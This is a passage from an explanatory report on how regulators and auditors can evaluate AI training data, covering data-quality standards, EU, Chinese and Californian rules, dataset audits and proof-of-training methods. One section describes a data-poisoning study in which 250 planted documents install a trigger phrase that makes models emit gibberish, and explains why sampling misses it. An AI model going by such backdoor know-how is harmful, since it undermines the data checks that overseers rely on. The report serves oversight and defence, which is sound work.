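If the target is 90%, the dataset passes for the hospital but fails for the clinic. The failure matters medically because children's growth plates can look like fractures on an X-ray, and the tool was trained on data from only 20 young patients.

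The company could fix this by adding 400 X-rays of children. The overlap with the clinic's patients would rise to 90%, just enough to pass. But the overlap with the hospital's patients would fall to 70%, so the dataset would fail there, even though it still contains all the X-rays from the version that passed. The company could leave the children's X-rays out of the training data for the hospital's version of the tool. A low score is a reason to look at the data, but it doesn't always mean the data is bad.

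A different formula can hide the problem completely. ETSI measures coverage as the share of required categories that appear in a dataset. The original dataset contains all three age groups, so its coverage is 100%.

The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) points out that balance and representativeness can differ because real-world cases aren't evenly distributed. If only one in ten patients with a sore wrist has broken it, a representative dataset has a balance of 0.11. A developer may want far more fractures than that, so that the tool has enough examples to learn from.

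### Why few people use the official formulas

According to Jung and colleagues, hardly anyone uses the ISO measures, because the standards leave out the hardest step. One measure of accuracy, for example, is the share of values that are "syntactically accurate", but the standard doesn't explain how to decide which values qualify. Companies instead use software for simpler checks, such as finding blanks or values outside a set range. Each company writes its own rules, so nobody can compare the results.

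Jung and colleagues sorted the ISO measures by what it takes to automate them. Some, such as counting blanks, need only the data. Others also need a reference, such as a list of valid values, which software can learn from a clean dataset or an expert can supply. The rest, including representativeness, need human judgement. In the X-ray example, someone had to decide to compare ages and then find out how old the clinic's patients were.

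The researchers wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested it by deliberately damaging a hospital dataset of 1,000 rows. The choice of measure affected the result even in the undamaged data, where about 99% of the values were present but only 83% of the rows had no gaps.

They then replaced half the values in some columns with other values from the same column, so that, for example, one hospital's address might appear beside another's name. Syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004, because each wrong value was still valid. Semantic accuracy, which a language model scored by judging whether each value fitted the rest of its row, fell by 0.57. A company that wanted to report good accuracy could choose the syntactic measure and still meet the standard.

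One ISO measure improved as the data got worse. It treats repeated values as a sign of inconsistency, so typing errors raised the score by creating unique values. The measure makes sense for a column of identity numbers but not for a column of hospital types.

These formulas suit tables much better than the text that chatbots learn from. ISO/IEC 5259-2 officially covers text and images too, but a web page has no fields that could be blank, and nobody has a list of everything a complete collection of human writing should contain. A few measures still work for this text, such as label accuracy for the examples used in post-training, and similarity, which is used to detect too many near-identical items. For most of the others, a chatbot developer would have to write its own list of requirements before it could count anything.

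### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. Whether data meets these requirements depends on the system's intended purpose. Developers must also examine their data for bias and gaps.

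The article contains no numbers. Terms like "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" have to be loose because the same article covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Even so, the original X-ray dataset would almost certainly break the rule if the company sold its tool to the family clinic, and an inspector could see that from the ages alone. It is harder to say whether the dataset would be representative enough if children made up 8% of a hospital's patients instead of none.

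Lawyers and engineers also use the same words differently. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a European survey, reports that data engineers often judge completeness record by record, while the Act's definition also includes how well the data covers a population. An engineer would call the X-ray dataset 98% complete, but a regulator thinking of the clinic would call it incomplete because it leaves out most of the children.

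Developers also have to prove what they did. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner describes requests for "evidence of accuracy checks, bias assessments, and documentation of how the data were handled". A team can easily keep that evidence while building a dataset, but reconstructing it years later is hard, especially if the data came from another company.

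To check whether a set of job applications represents ethnic minorities fairly, a developer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, but European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need the information to detect and correct bias. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extended this exception to developers and users of AI systems generally, provided the processing is strictly necessary.

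Article 10 covers high-risk systems, so it sets no minimum quality for the pre-training data of a general-purpose model. How it applies is less clear when a company builds a hiring tool on top of someone else's chatbot. The company can check the job applications it used for fine-tuning, but it probably can't see the trillions of tokens the chatbot was trained on.

### The missing European standard

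The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to supply the detail, including a standard for the "governance and quality of data sets used to build AI systems", according to DIN, the German standards institute. The draft standard has the working number prEN 18284. To prepare for it, the standards bodies wrote a technical report, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (iTeh Standards), which compares the Act's provisions on data with existing standards.

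Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Regulators then assume that the developer meets the part of the law that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

Europe adopted the standard ISO/IEC 5259-2 without changes in May 2025, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records. But adoption alone doesn't create the legal presumption, and a standard that lets companies set their own targets would be a weak basis for it. The new standard will have to address when data is good enough, though probably not with a single number for every use. It could more plausibly require developers to set targets, justify them and keep the results. An auditor would then spend as much time on the developer's reasoning as on its data.

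The EU delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards were late. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the dataset standard is late again, Article 10 will apply without it, and developers will have to interpret the article's wording themselves.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are treated differently. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 10. That gives developers with doubtful data a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

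### China's numerical test

China has the clearest numerical test of training data. It appears in a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, formally State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but officials can use it when they register and test services that could influence public opinion. Its checks follow the data from source to training:

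1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a supplier, the developer examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect it.
2. After collection, the developer samples each source again and applies the same limit.
3. The developer filters all the data, using keywords, classifiers, checks by hand or other methods.
4. People then examine at least 4,000 random items for each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must pass. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

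The 5% limits are among the standard's main requirements. The numbers in the last step come from an appendix marked "for reference", so they are suggestions for checking compliance. China's 2024 rules used the same sample size and pass rate for the manual check.

An item passes if it has none of the problems on an official list. The 2024 document, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, defines the pass rate by 31 kinds of risk, and the current standard also lists 31. The risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, pornography, many kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Only the last two on the list concern inaccurate or unhelpful content, and they apply to specialised services such as medical advice.

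The test therefore measures something quite different from what Article 10 covers. A collection of dull, outdated and badly written web pages could score 100% if it broke no rules. The standard calls for several sources for each language and type of data, but it sets no target for how representative they must be.

Other checks in the appendix concern provenance. An assessor draws at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself, and every one must have a record of where it came from. The assessor also draws 100 items, and the developer fails if the owner of any of them had expressly refused to let others collect it. If 1% of the data were forbidden, a sample of 100 would still contain none of it 37% of the time. A companion standard would make tracing easier by requiring developers to attach details such as the web address and dataset name to every item, according to Digital Policy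 Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

The same standard also requires a test of behaviour, in which at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks. Its appendix describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which developers should update every month. This test is a more direct check on what users see, but the data checks add evidence about copyright, consent and sources that a model's answers can't provide.

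It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts whether China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

### What a sample of 4,000 can show

A random sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate a common problem well. If 96% of the items pass, the usual 95% margin of error is

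1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percentage points. The true pass rate is probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. The margin is practically the same whether the dataset has a million items or a trillion, so the check stays cheap as datasets grow.

The developer may have up to 160 bad items in the sample. How likely it is to pass depends on the true share.

| Bad items in the whole dataset | Expected in a sample of 4,000 | Chance of passing |
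|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 0.04 | Practically 100% |

The test is therefore good at separating a dataset with 5% bad items from one with 3.5%. Whether 4% is an acceptable limit is another matter. In a collection the size of Llama 3's, 4% would be more than 600 billion tokens of prohibited text, assuming that bad items are as long as the others. (The standard's definitions don't say what counts as an item, so a one-line comment and a whole book might count equally.)

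The margin of error is also valid only if the reviewers are always right. If they miss one bad item in five, a dataset with 5% bad items will appear to have 4%, and its chance of passing will rise from almost zero to about half. For some categories, careful reviewers may disagree, for example about whether an article harms the national image.

The higher pass mark for software may be meant to compensate for this kind of mistake. If 4% of the items are bad and the software detects only half of them, it will report that 98% pass, so the two pass marks would describe the same dataset. The standard doesn't give this as the reason. If a developer's software detects even fewer bad items, the automated test becomes easier to pass.

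Rare content is where sampling fails. Suppose that one document in 100,000 contains instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. In a collection of a billion documents, that is 10,000 documents. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

so the reviewers will see none of them about 96% of the time. They would need to read roughly 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding one. Even then the dataset would pass, because one bad item is far below the limit of 4%.

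The automated check covers a tenth of the collection, or 100 million documents, which would include about 1,000 of the dangerous ones. But if the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, reviewers will have to find those 1,000 among about a million false alarms. *Deep Ignorance* showed that such texts can affect a model's knowledge. A regulator worried about them needs a targeted search with its own pass mark.

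### Rules that only require a description

According to the European Commission, developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the EU AI Act's documentation duties, but they still have to publish the summary of training content. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's template has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, and another for how the developer processed the data. It doesn't set a minimum quality for any of them, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a poor dataset.

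Some answers are also very broad. A developer can report the amount of text by ticking a box, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That 10,000-fold range is too wide to use for estimating training compute with the 6ND formula.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, covers more products. It applies to generative AI systems and services available to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022, with a few exceptions, such as some systems for national defence. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data online. Among other things, it must give:

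- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and when it was collected
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Like the EU's summary requirement, AB 2013 sets no minimum for data quality. It doesn't require developers to send their datasets to a regulator, and it contains no penalties of its own.

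A description can still be useful to someone who knows what to look for. If the X-ray company disclosed that its images came from adult hospitals, a doctor at the family clinic would see the problem. If it disclosed only that the data came from "licensed medical sources", a hurried reader might be satisfied, but the doctor could learn nothing from it. The value of these laws therefore depends on how specific the companies' answers are.

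### How good the disclosures are

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has developed a way to grade the EU summaries. *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 questions and weights each one by its importance. Each summary receives one percentage for transparency, which measures how clearly, fully, consistently and correctly it gives the required information, and another for usefulness, which measures whether readers can find and understand the summary.

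Suppose a company answers the questions about the developer's identity with its full name and only a general enquiries address. For transparency, it gets 5 points for naming itself and 5 for giving an address, but misses another 5 because the address isn't a specific contact point. That makes 10 out of 15, or 67%. It gets 5 out of 5 for usefulness, because readers can tell which company it is. A whole summary that scored 67% for transparency would earn a C+ ("adequate"). An A+ requires at least 95%, and anything below 25% is an F.

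Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement. More importantly, they assume for now that what a company writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A high grade would therefore show that a company had filled in the form well, but it would be little evidence that the answers were true and no evidence that the data was good.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

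The fall may be partly due to changes in the index, which added harder questions about data and included companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. But the gap between companies is too wide for these changes to explain. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can publish a great deal, although a company that sells mainly to businesses and isn't competing for the most capable model may have less to lose by doing so.

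This secrecy makes input evaluation difficult because outsiders can learn about a company's training data only from the company, whereas they can test its chatbot by buying a subscription.

The index came out before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models, so it can't show whether legal duties have made companies more open. Early signs from Europe are poor, because the duty to publish a summary had already applied to new models for a full year when the AI Office sent its formal requests in August 2026.

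## Can a training dataset be audited?

A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, slightly smaller than the one Meta used for Llama 3, contains about 10 trillion English words. At a typical adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, 350,000 people would need a full working year to read it. A team of 20 working full-time for a month would read about one word in 200,000.

Computers can process the whole dataset. Running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over it would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than 1% of the training compute of Llama 3 405B, and would cost about $300,000 at the speed and price used earlier. But even a very accurate classifier would produce millions of false alarms for people to sort through.

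Auditors therefore combine several imperfect methods. Checking a random sample, like China's check of 4,000 items, takes little work but will almost certainly miss rare content. A search can cover the whole dataset but finds only what the auditor thought to look for.

### What outsiders found in open datasets

The best-known audit, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), looked for images of child sexual abuse (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of the list to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

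Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly compared hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files, with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash can also match a resized copy. The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to child-protection organisations, and a Canadian one confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Thiel also found new cases by using classifiers and searching for images similar to known ones, and outsiders verified these cases.

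The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outsiders validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. About one link in 5.8 million was a validated instance, so a random sample of 4,000 links would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including any. The audit worked because other organisations had spent years compiling lists of what to look for.

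LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it and published a revised version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the links with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Stanford, and removed the 2,236 links that matched. It calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound applies only to images those organisations already knew about, and Stanford's count of suspected instances was higher. LAION had filtered the original dataset before releasing it, and concluded that filters alone aren't reliable enough.

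People who still had the old dataset could clean it by comparing it with the new one. The revision also dropped tens of millions of other links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones led to abuse images. But nobody could make everyone with a copy clean it, and cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a similar public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it and used software to read any text in the images and flag possible names, account numbers and other personal details. Many flags were wrong, often because the software mistook random digits for account numbers, so people had to check them.

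The search for résumés took several rounds of checking. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters, and 3,634 of the images were still online. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team matched 168 to real people, mostly through LinkedIn. Scaling up by 1,000 and allowing for sampling error gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés and cover letters from real people in the full dataset. The true number is probably higher, since the method missed résumés without the keywords and people without public profiles.

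The sample also contained images of credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. An auditor who only asked whether the creators had blurred faces would not have discovered this.

In its first large audit, in 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the licences and sources of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time. Even a correct licence may not cover all of the data. CommonPool's licence allows commercial use, but it applies only to the table of links and captions, not to the images.

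The Initiative's 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains found that within a year, website owners had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Whether developers had permission to copy a page can therefore depend on when they copied it. CommonPool draws on copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many sites added such restrictions.

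All these audits were possible because anyone could download the data. Midjourney and Google had disclosed that they trained image generators on parts of LAION-5B, so the findings were also relevant to their products. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't run the same searches on it. As a result, open datasets get most of the bad publicity, although an undisclosed dataset collected from the same web probably has many of the same problems. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage companies to disclose even less.

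### Why 250 documents can matter

A dataset can be good on average and still contain a few documents that do serious harm. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested how many harmful documents an attacker would need to plant in training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Planting 250 documents taught models of every size to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase, but planting 100 did not.

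The number of planted documents needed to affect a model stayed about the same across model sizes, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, and so would need to plant more documents to affect larger models, which train on more text. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

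Suppose an auditor scores every document in a dataset of 200 million for quality, and the average is 80 out of 100. If all 250 planted documents score zero, they lower the average by 0.0001 points. A random sample of 4,000 documents has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them. Behavioural tests may not help either, because the models behave normally unless a tester happens to use the phrase.

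Anthropic stresses that these were simple attacks with low-stakes effects. The pretraining experiments also only covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. If the number of planted documents stayed constant for a dataset the size of Llama 3's, the planted text would make up about one token in 37 million. An auditor would be more likely to prevent such an attack by checking which sources strangers can edit and who can access the data after collection than by scoring the documents.

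### Is this the dataset the developer used?

A developer could train on one dataset and show the auditor a cleaner one. Hashes partly solve this problem. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, combines the hashes into one short code and gives the code to the regulator. If the developer later shows an auditor a dataset with even one letter changed, the codes won't match. The developer can share the code without revealing the text.

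This "commitment" fixes the contents of a dataset but doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check, which they call proof-of-training-data:

1. The developer uses the hashes to generate a random number, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one document changes the whole order, so it is very hard to find a different dataset afterwards that fits the same training run.
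2. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. The auditor receives the data, the code and the saved copies. A model briefly remembers the text it has just seen unusually well, so each copy should predict the preceding segment of data better than other text.
4. If a segment looks suspicious, the auditor repeats that part of the training and checks whether the result is close to the developer's.

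The memory tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when run with 1% of the data. For Llama 3 405B, that compute would cost roughly $600,000 at the price used earlier, plus the cost of repeating any segments.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on small models, mainly one with 124 million parameters. The method exposed invented copies and a history spliced together from two training runs. Secretly added data was harder to detect because an auditor can't test whether a model remembers texts the auditor doesn't know about. But when they added 5% computer code to one segment of web text, the model's parameters changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the training on that segment confirmed that something was wrong.

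A developer that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments can still escape detection. Choi and colleagues say the method therefore can't yet find copyright violations or planted documents like those in the 250-document study. The method is much better suited to catching a developer that misreports a large part of its dataset.

Training records are weak evidence without a fixed data order. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can forge a log in which the same model appears to have been trained without a particular text. The developer could then cite the log to deny having used that text.

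Ideally, a developer would give the auditor a mathematical proof of the whole training run that revealed neither the data nor the model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider this impractical for large language models because of the computation required. They instead prove facts about the finished model, such as how well it predicts texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the covered operations took 131 seconds. The proof confirms how the model performs without revealing its parameters, but it does not show which data the model was trained on. *ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer to showing this by linking a model's response to a declared dataset, but it also does not prove every step of training.

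### Can a test show that a model saw a text?

An auditor can also examine the model instead of the developer's records. A model usually predicts a text it was trained on slightly better than a similar text that was not in its training data. Membership inference tests use this difference to judge whether a text was in the training data. Researchers often measure the tests' accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

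Researchers reported an AUC of around 0.8 for some early tests, but many of these compared older texts from the training data with newer ones from after the model's cut-off date, so a test could score well just by detecting a text's age. Researchers now try to match the two groups, and the scores are much lower.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used one of the strongest methods, which compares the model with many others trained with and without the text. They trained more than 4,000 models. Under realistic conditions, where a model is trained on each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for a model with a billion parameters. Repetition made texts easier to recognise, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half as much text.

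The latest results are no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and matched the groups for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to recognise than other text. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed the AUC of some tests by up to 0.42. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) looked only at post-training, using about 2.5 million examples, and the best of its 12 main tests averaged 0.529.

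An AUC of 0.68 isn't enough to accuse anyone. If the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of the same width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts will detect only about 16% of used ones. If one in ten of the texts an auditor tests was in the training data, nearly three-quarters of the flagged texts will be false alarms.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for the poor results. A model trains on most texts only once, among a vast number of others, so each has little effect on it. Many texts also overlap. If a newspaper article quotes a press release that appears on 100 other websites, a model trained on those websites may predict most of the article accurately even if the article wasn't in its training data.

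*Excess Separability* (2026) explains that testing a whole collection is easier than testing a single article because many weak signals add up. Suppose a publisher has 5,000 articles that it thinks a developer used and 5,000 similar ones that it never released. If the test has an AUC of 0.53 on single articles, the average scores of the two groups would differ by more than five standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. With 100 articles in each group, the difference would be less than one standard error.

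But small differences between the groups also add up. If the unreleased articles were rougher drafts, 5,000 of them could produce an equally convincing result even though the developer had used none of the publisher's work.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more general objection. Proving that a developer used a text requires showing that the test would rarely give the same result if the developer hadn't used it. That would require a version of the model trained without the text, which outsiders can't produce.

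They recommend other evidence, such as "canaries", which are random strings that a publisher hides in its pages. For example, the publisher generates 1,000 strings and publishes only one, picked at random. A model that was not trained on those pages has only a one in 1,000 chance of rating the published string as more predictable than all the others. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, can work in a similar way. Reproducing distinctive text word for word is also strong evidence that a model was trained on it. However, canaries and watermarks help only if the publisher added them before the developer copied the pages, and models never reproduce most of their training text word for word.

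A regulator may also need to confirm that a developer excluded certain data, such as a set of medical records. If a membership test doesn't detect the records, that doesn't show they were excluded, because these tests usually miss texts that the developer did use. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a test for exclusion, based on how the model and several reference models rank the same texts.

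### Secrets, laws and missing data

Developers often treat their choice of data as a trade secret, but proof-of-training-data requires them to show an auditor their data, code and model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes and bring the data itself to an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think such a cluster would be hard to arrange for checking compute, and one used to audit training data would also have to hold the developer's whole dataset.

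An auditor that copies the dataset may take on some of its legal problems. Much of the web is under copyright, so copying it for an audit may need permission or a legal exception. EU privacy law protects personal data even when it is public, whereas laws in California and Oregon exempt much public information. EU law also generally prohibits processing sensitive details, such as health or religion, unless a specific condition applies, though it makes some allowances for research. Hong and colleagues kept their images on a secure server and changed details in their published examples so that readers couldn't identify anyone.

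Privacy law can also require developers to delete evidence. If a patient has a medical record deleted from a dataset, a later auditor can't read that record, even though the model was trained on it. A stored hash could show that the developer hadn't replaced the record, but not what the record contained.

Other data disappears because websites change. CommonPool is a list of links, so each user has to download the images. Its creators had downloaded all of them, but when Hong and colleagues tried about two years later, 21.4% of the links in their sample failed. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in nearly a fifth the website refused access. An auditor who starts from the links therefore sees a different dataset from the one a developer downloaded earlier. Good records help. LAION stored hashes of its images in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping in false ones, and later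 used them to find abuse images without opening any links.

Synthetic data is hard to trace even when nothing is missing. Suppose a developer buys a million practice doctor-patient conversations written by another company's chatbot. An auditor can look for errors in them but can't trace a doubtful claim about a dose to a textbook or a website. If the chatbot learned from stolen medical records, the conversations may not show it.

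Some training data doesn't exist until training is under way. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and then learns from them, so the developer can't commit to the full dataset or its order in advance. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to this kind of training. Membership tests are a poor substitute, since none of the main ones in *WildTrace* scored above 0.571 on any task at the reinforcement learning stage. An auditor could still examine the problems the developer set and the rules for scoring answers, which exist beforehand, but would need the developer's own log to see what the model wrote.

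## Who could audit several developers, and with what access?

An auditor working for one developer can use that developer's units and definitions, but a regulator that applies one threshold to several developers needs figures in common units and an auditor with access to the records behind them.

### Making honest figures comparable

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each report the chip time behind their latest model. Alder used 30 million hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and Birch used 10 million hours on H100s. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's rated speed with that of an H100. With 16-bit numbers, the A100 runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and the H100 at 989 trillion, so Alder's total is

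30 million × 312 / 989 ≈ 9.5 million H100-equivalent hours

Alder reported three times as many hours as Birch but had slightly less computing capacity.

This conversion assumes that both developers used 16-bit numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the A100 doesn't support. If Birch trained in that format, each A100 hour equals half as many H100 hours. The comparison also depends on how efficiently each developer used its chips.

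| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chip time | 30 million A100 hours | 10 million H100 hours |
| H100-equivalent hours, if both used 16-bit numbers | 9.5 million | 10 million |
| H100-equivalent hours, if Birch used 8-bit numbers | 4.7 million | 10 million |
| Operations in 16-bit, at 50% utilisation for Alder and 35% for Birch | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Alder ranks first in the last row. To apply a legal threshold, an auditor should therefore convert chip-hours into operations, using each developer's own utilisation. H100-equivalents are more useful for comparing whole chip fleets, or the shares of a fleet used for different activities. Dean and Larsen use them this way, and their sample log includes chips designed by NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

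Publishing the conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, wouldn't stop a company from choosing ones that make its capabilities research look smaller. When a model is writing answers, a chip's memory speed often limits it more than its arithmetic speed, so the same chip can be worth more for inference than for training. A single table from the regulator would prevent companies from choosing their own ratios, although someone would have to update it for every new chip.

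Token counts have a similar problem. If Alder cut up its text with Llama 2's tokeniser and Birch used Llama 3's, the same 40 trillion characters of English would come to 12.6 trillion tokens for Alder and 10.2 trillion for Birch. For estimating compute, that difference is real, because Alder's model has more tokens to process. For comparing how much text the models saw, characters are fairer, at least within one language. (A Chinese character carries much more information than an English letter.)

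Quality labels are the hardest to compare. Alder and Birch might both report that 80% of their web text is "high quality", but Alder may have trained its classifier on Wikipedia and Birch on popular Reddit explanations, and each company chooses its own cut-off. An auditor could get comparable scores by running one classifier on random samples from both datasets, but those scores would measure how closely each dataset matches the auditor's idea of good text. Plain counts, such as the share of text in each language, are much easier to compare, though they don't measure quality.

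### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body discussed here. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The documentation covers the compute used for training, the training time, and how the developer obtained and selected its data. The Office can therefore obtain compute records. It could probably also justify asking for samples of the training data, but would find it harder to argue that it needed all 15 trillion tokens.

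If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for source code and for access to the model through an API (a connection for other software) or by other technical means. A developer that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine.

Neither article mentions visits to data centres. The Office can insist on seeing a developer's chip records, but it would need another source, such as a cloud company or an electricity meter, to check that they are complete.

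### California's auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must describe each audit's limitations in the report and keep their records for at least ten years.

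The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The state had until January 2028 to publish the criteria, but an executive order later in September moved the deadline up to May 2027.

The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives these organisations no right to see a company's records, so they can examine compute logs and training data only if the company agrees. Both could fit the law's definition of an audit, which covers internal systems a company needs to comply with state law. For example, SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer's method of counting operations would seem to qualify. But the company decides whether to commission such an audit. Its main legal incentive is that, if someone sues over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to,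 but not conclusive of" the case. That incentive may not extend to an audit of its most sensitive records.

This may change. The expert panel that reported in November wants California to require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Such a requirement, like the one Illinois has already enacted, would do little to help auditors check inputs unless it came with a list of records they must be allowed to see.

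### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators already work inside AI companies by agreement. In October 2026, six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

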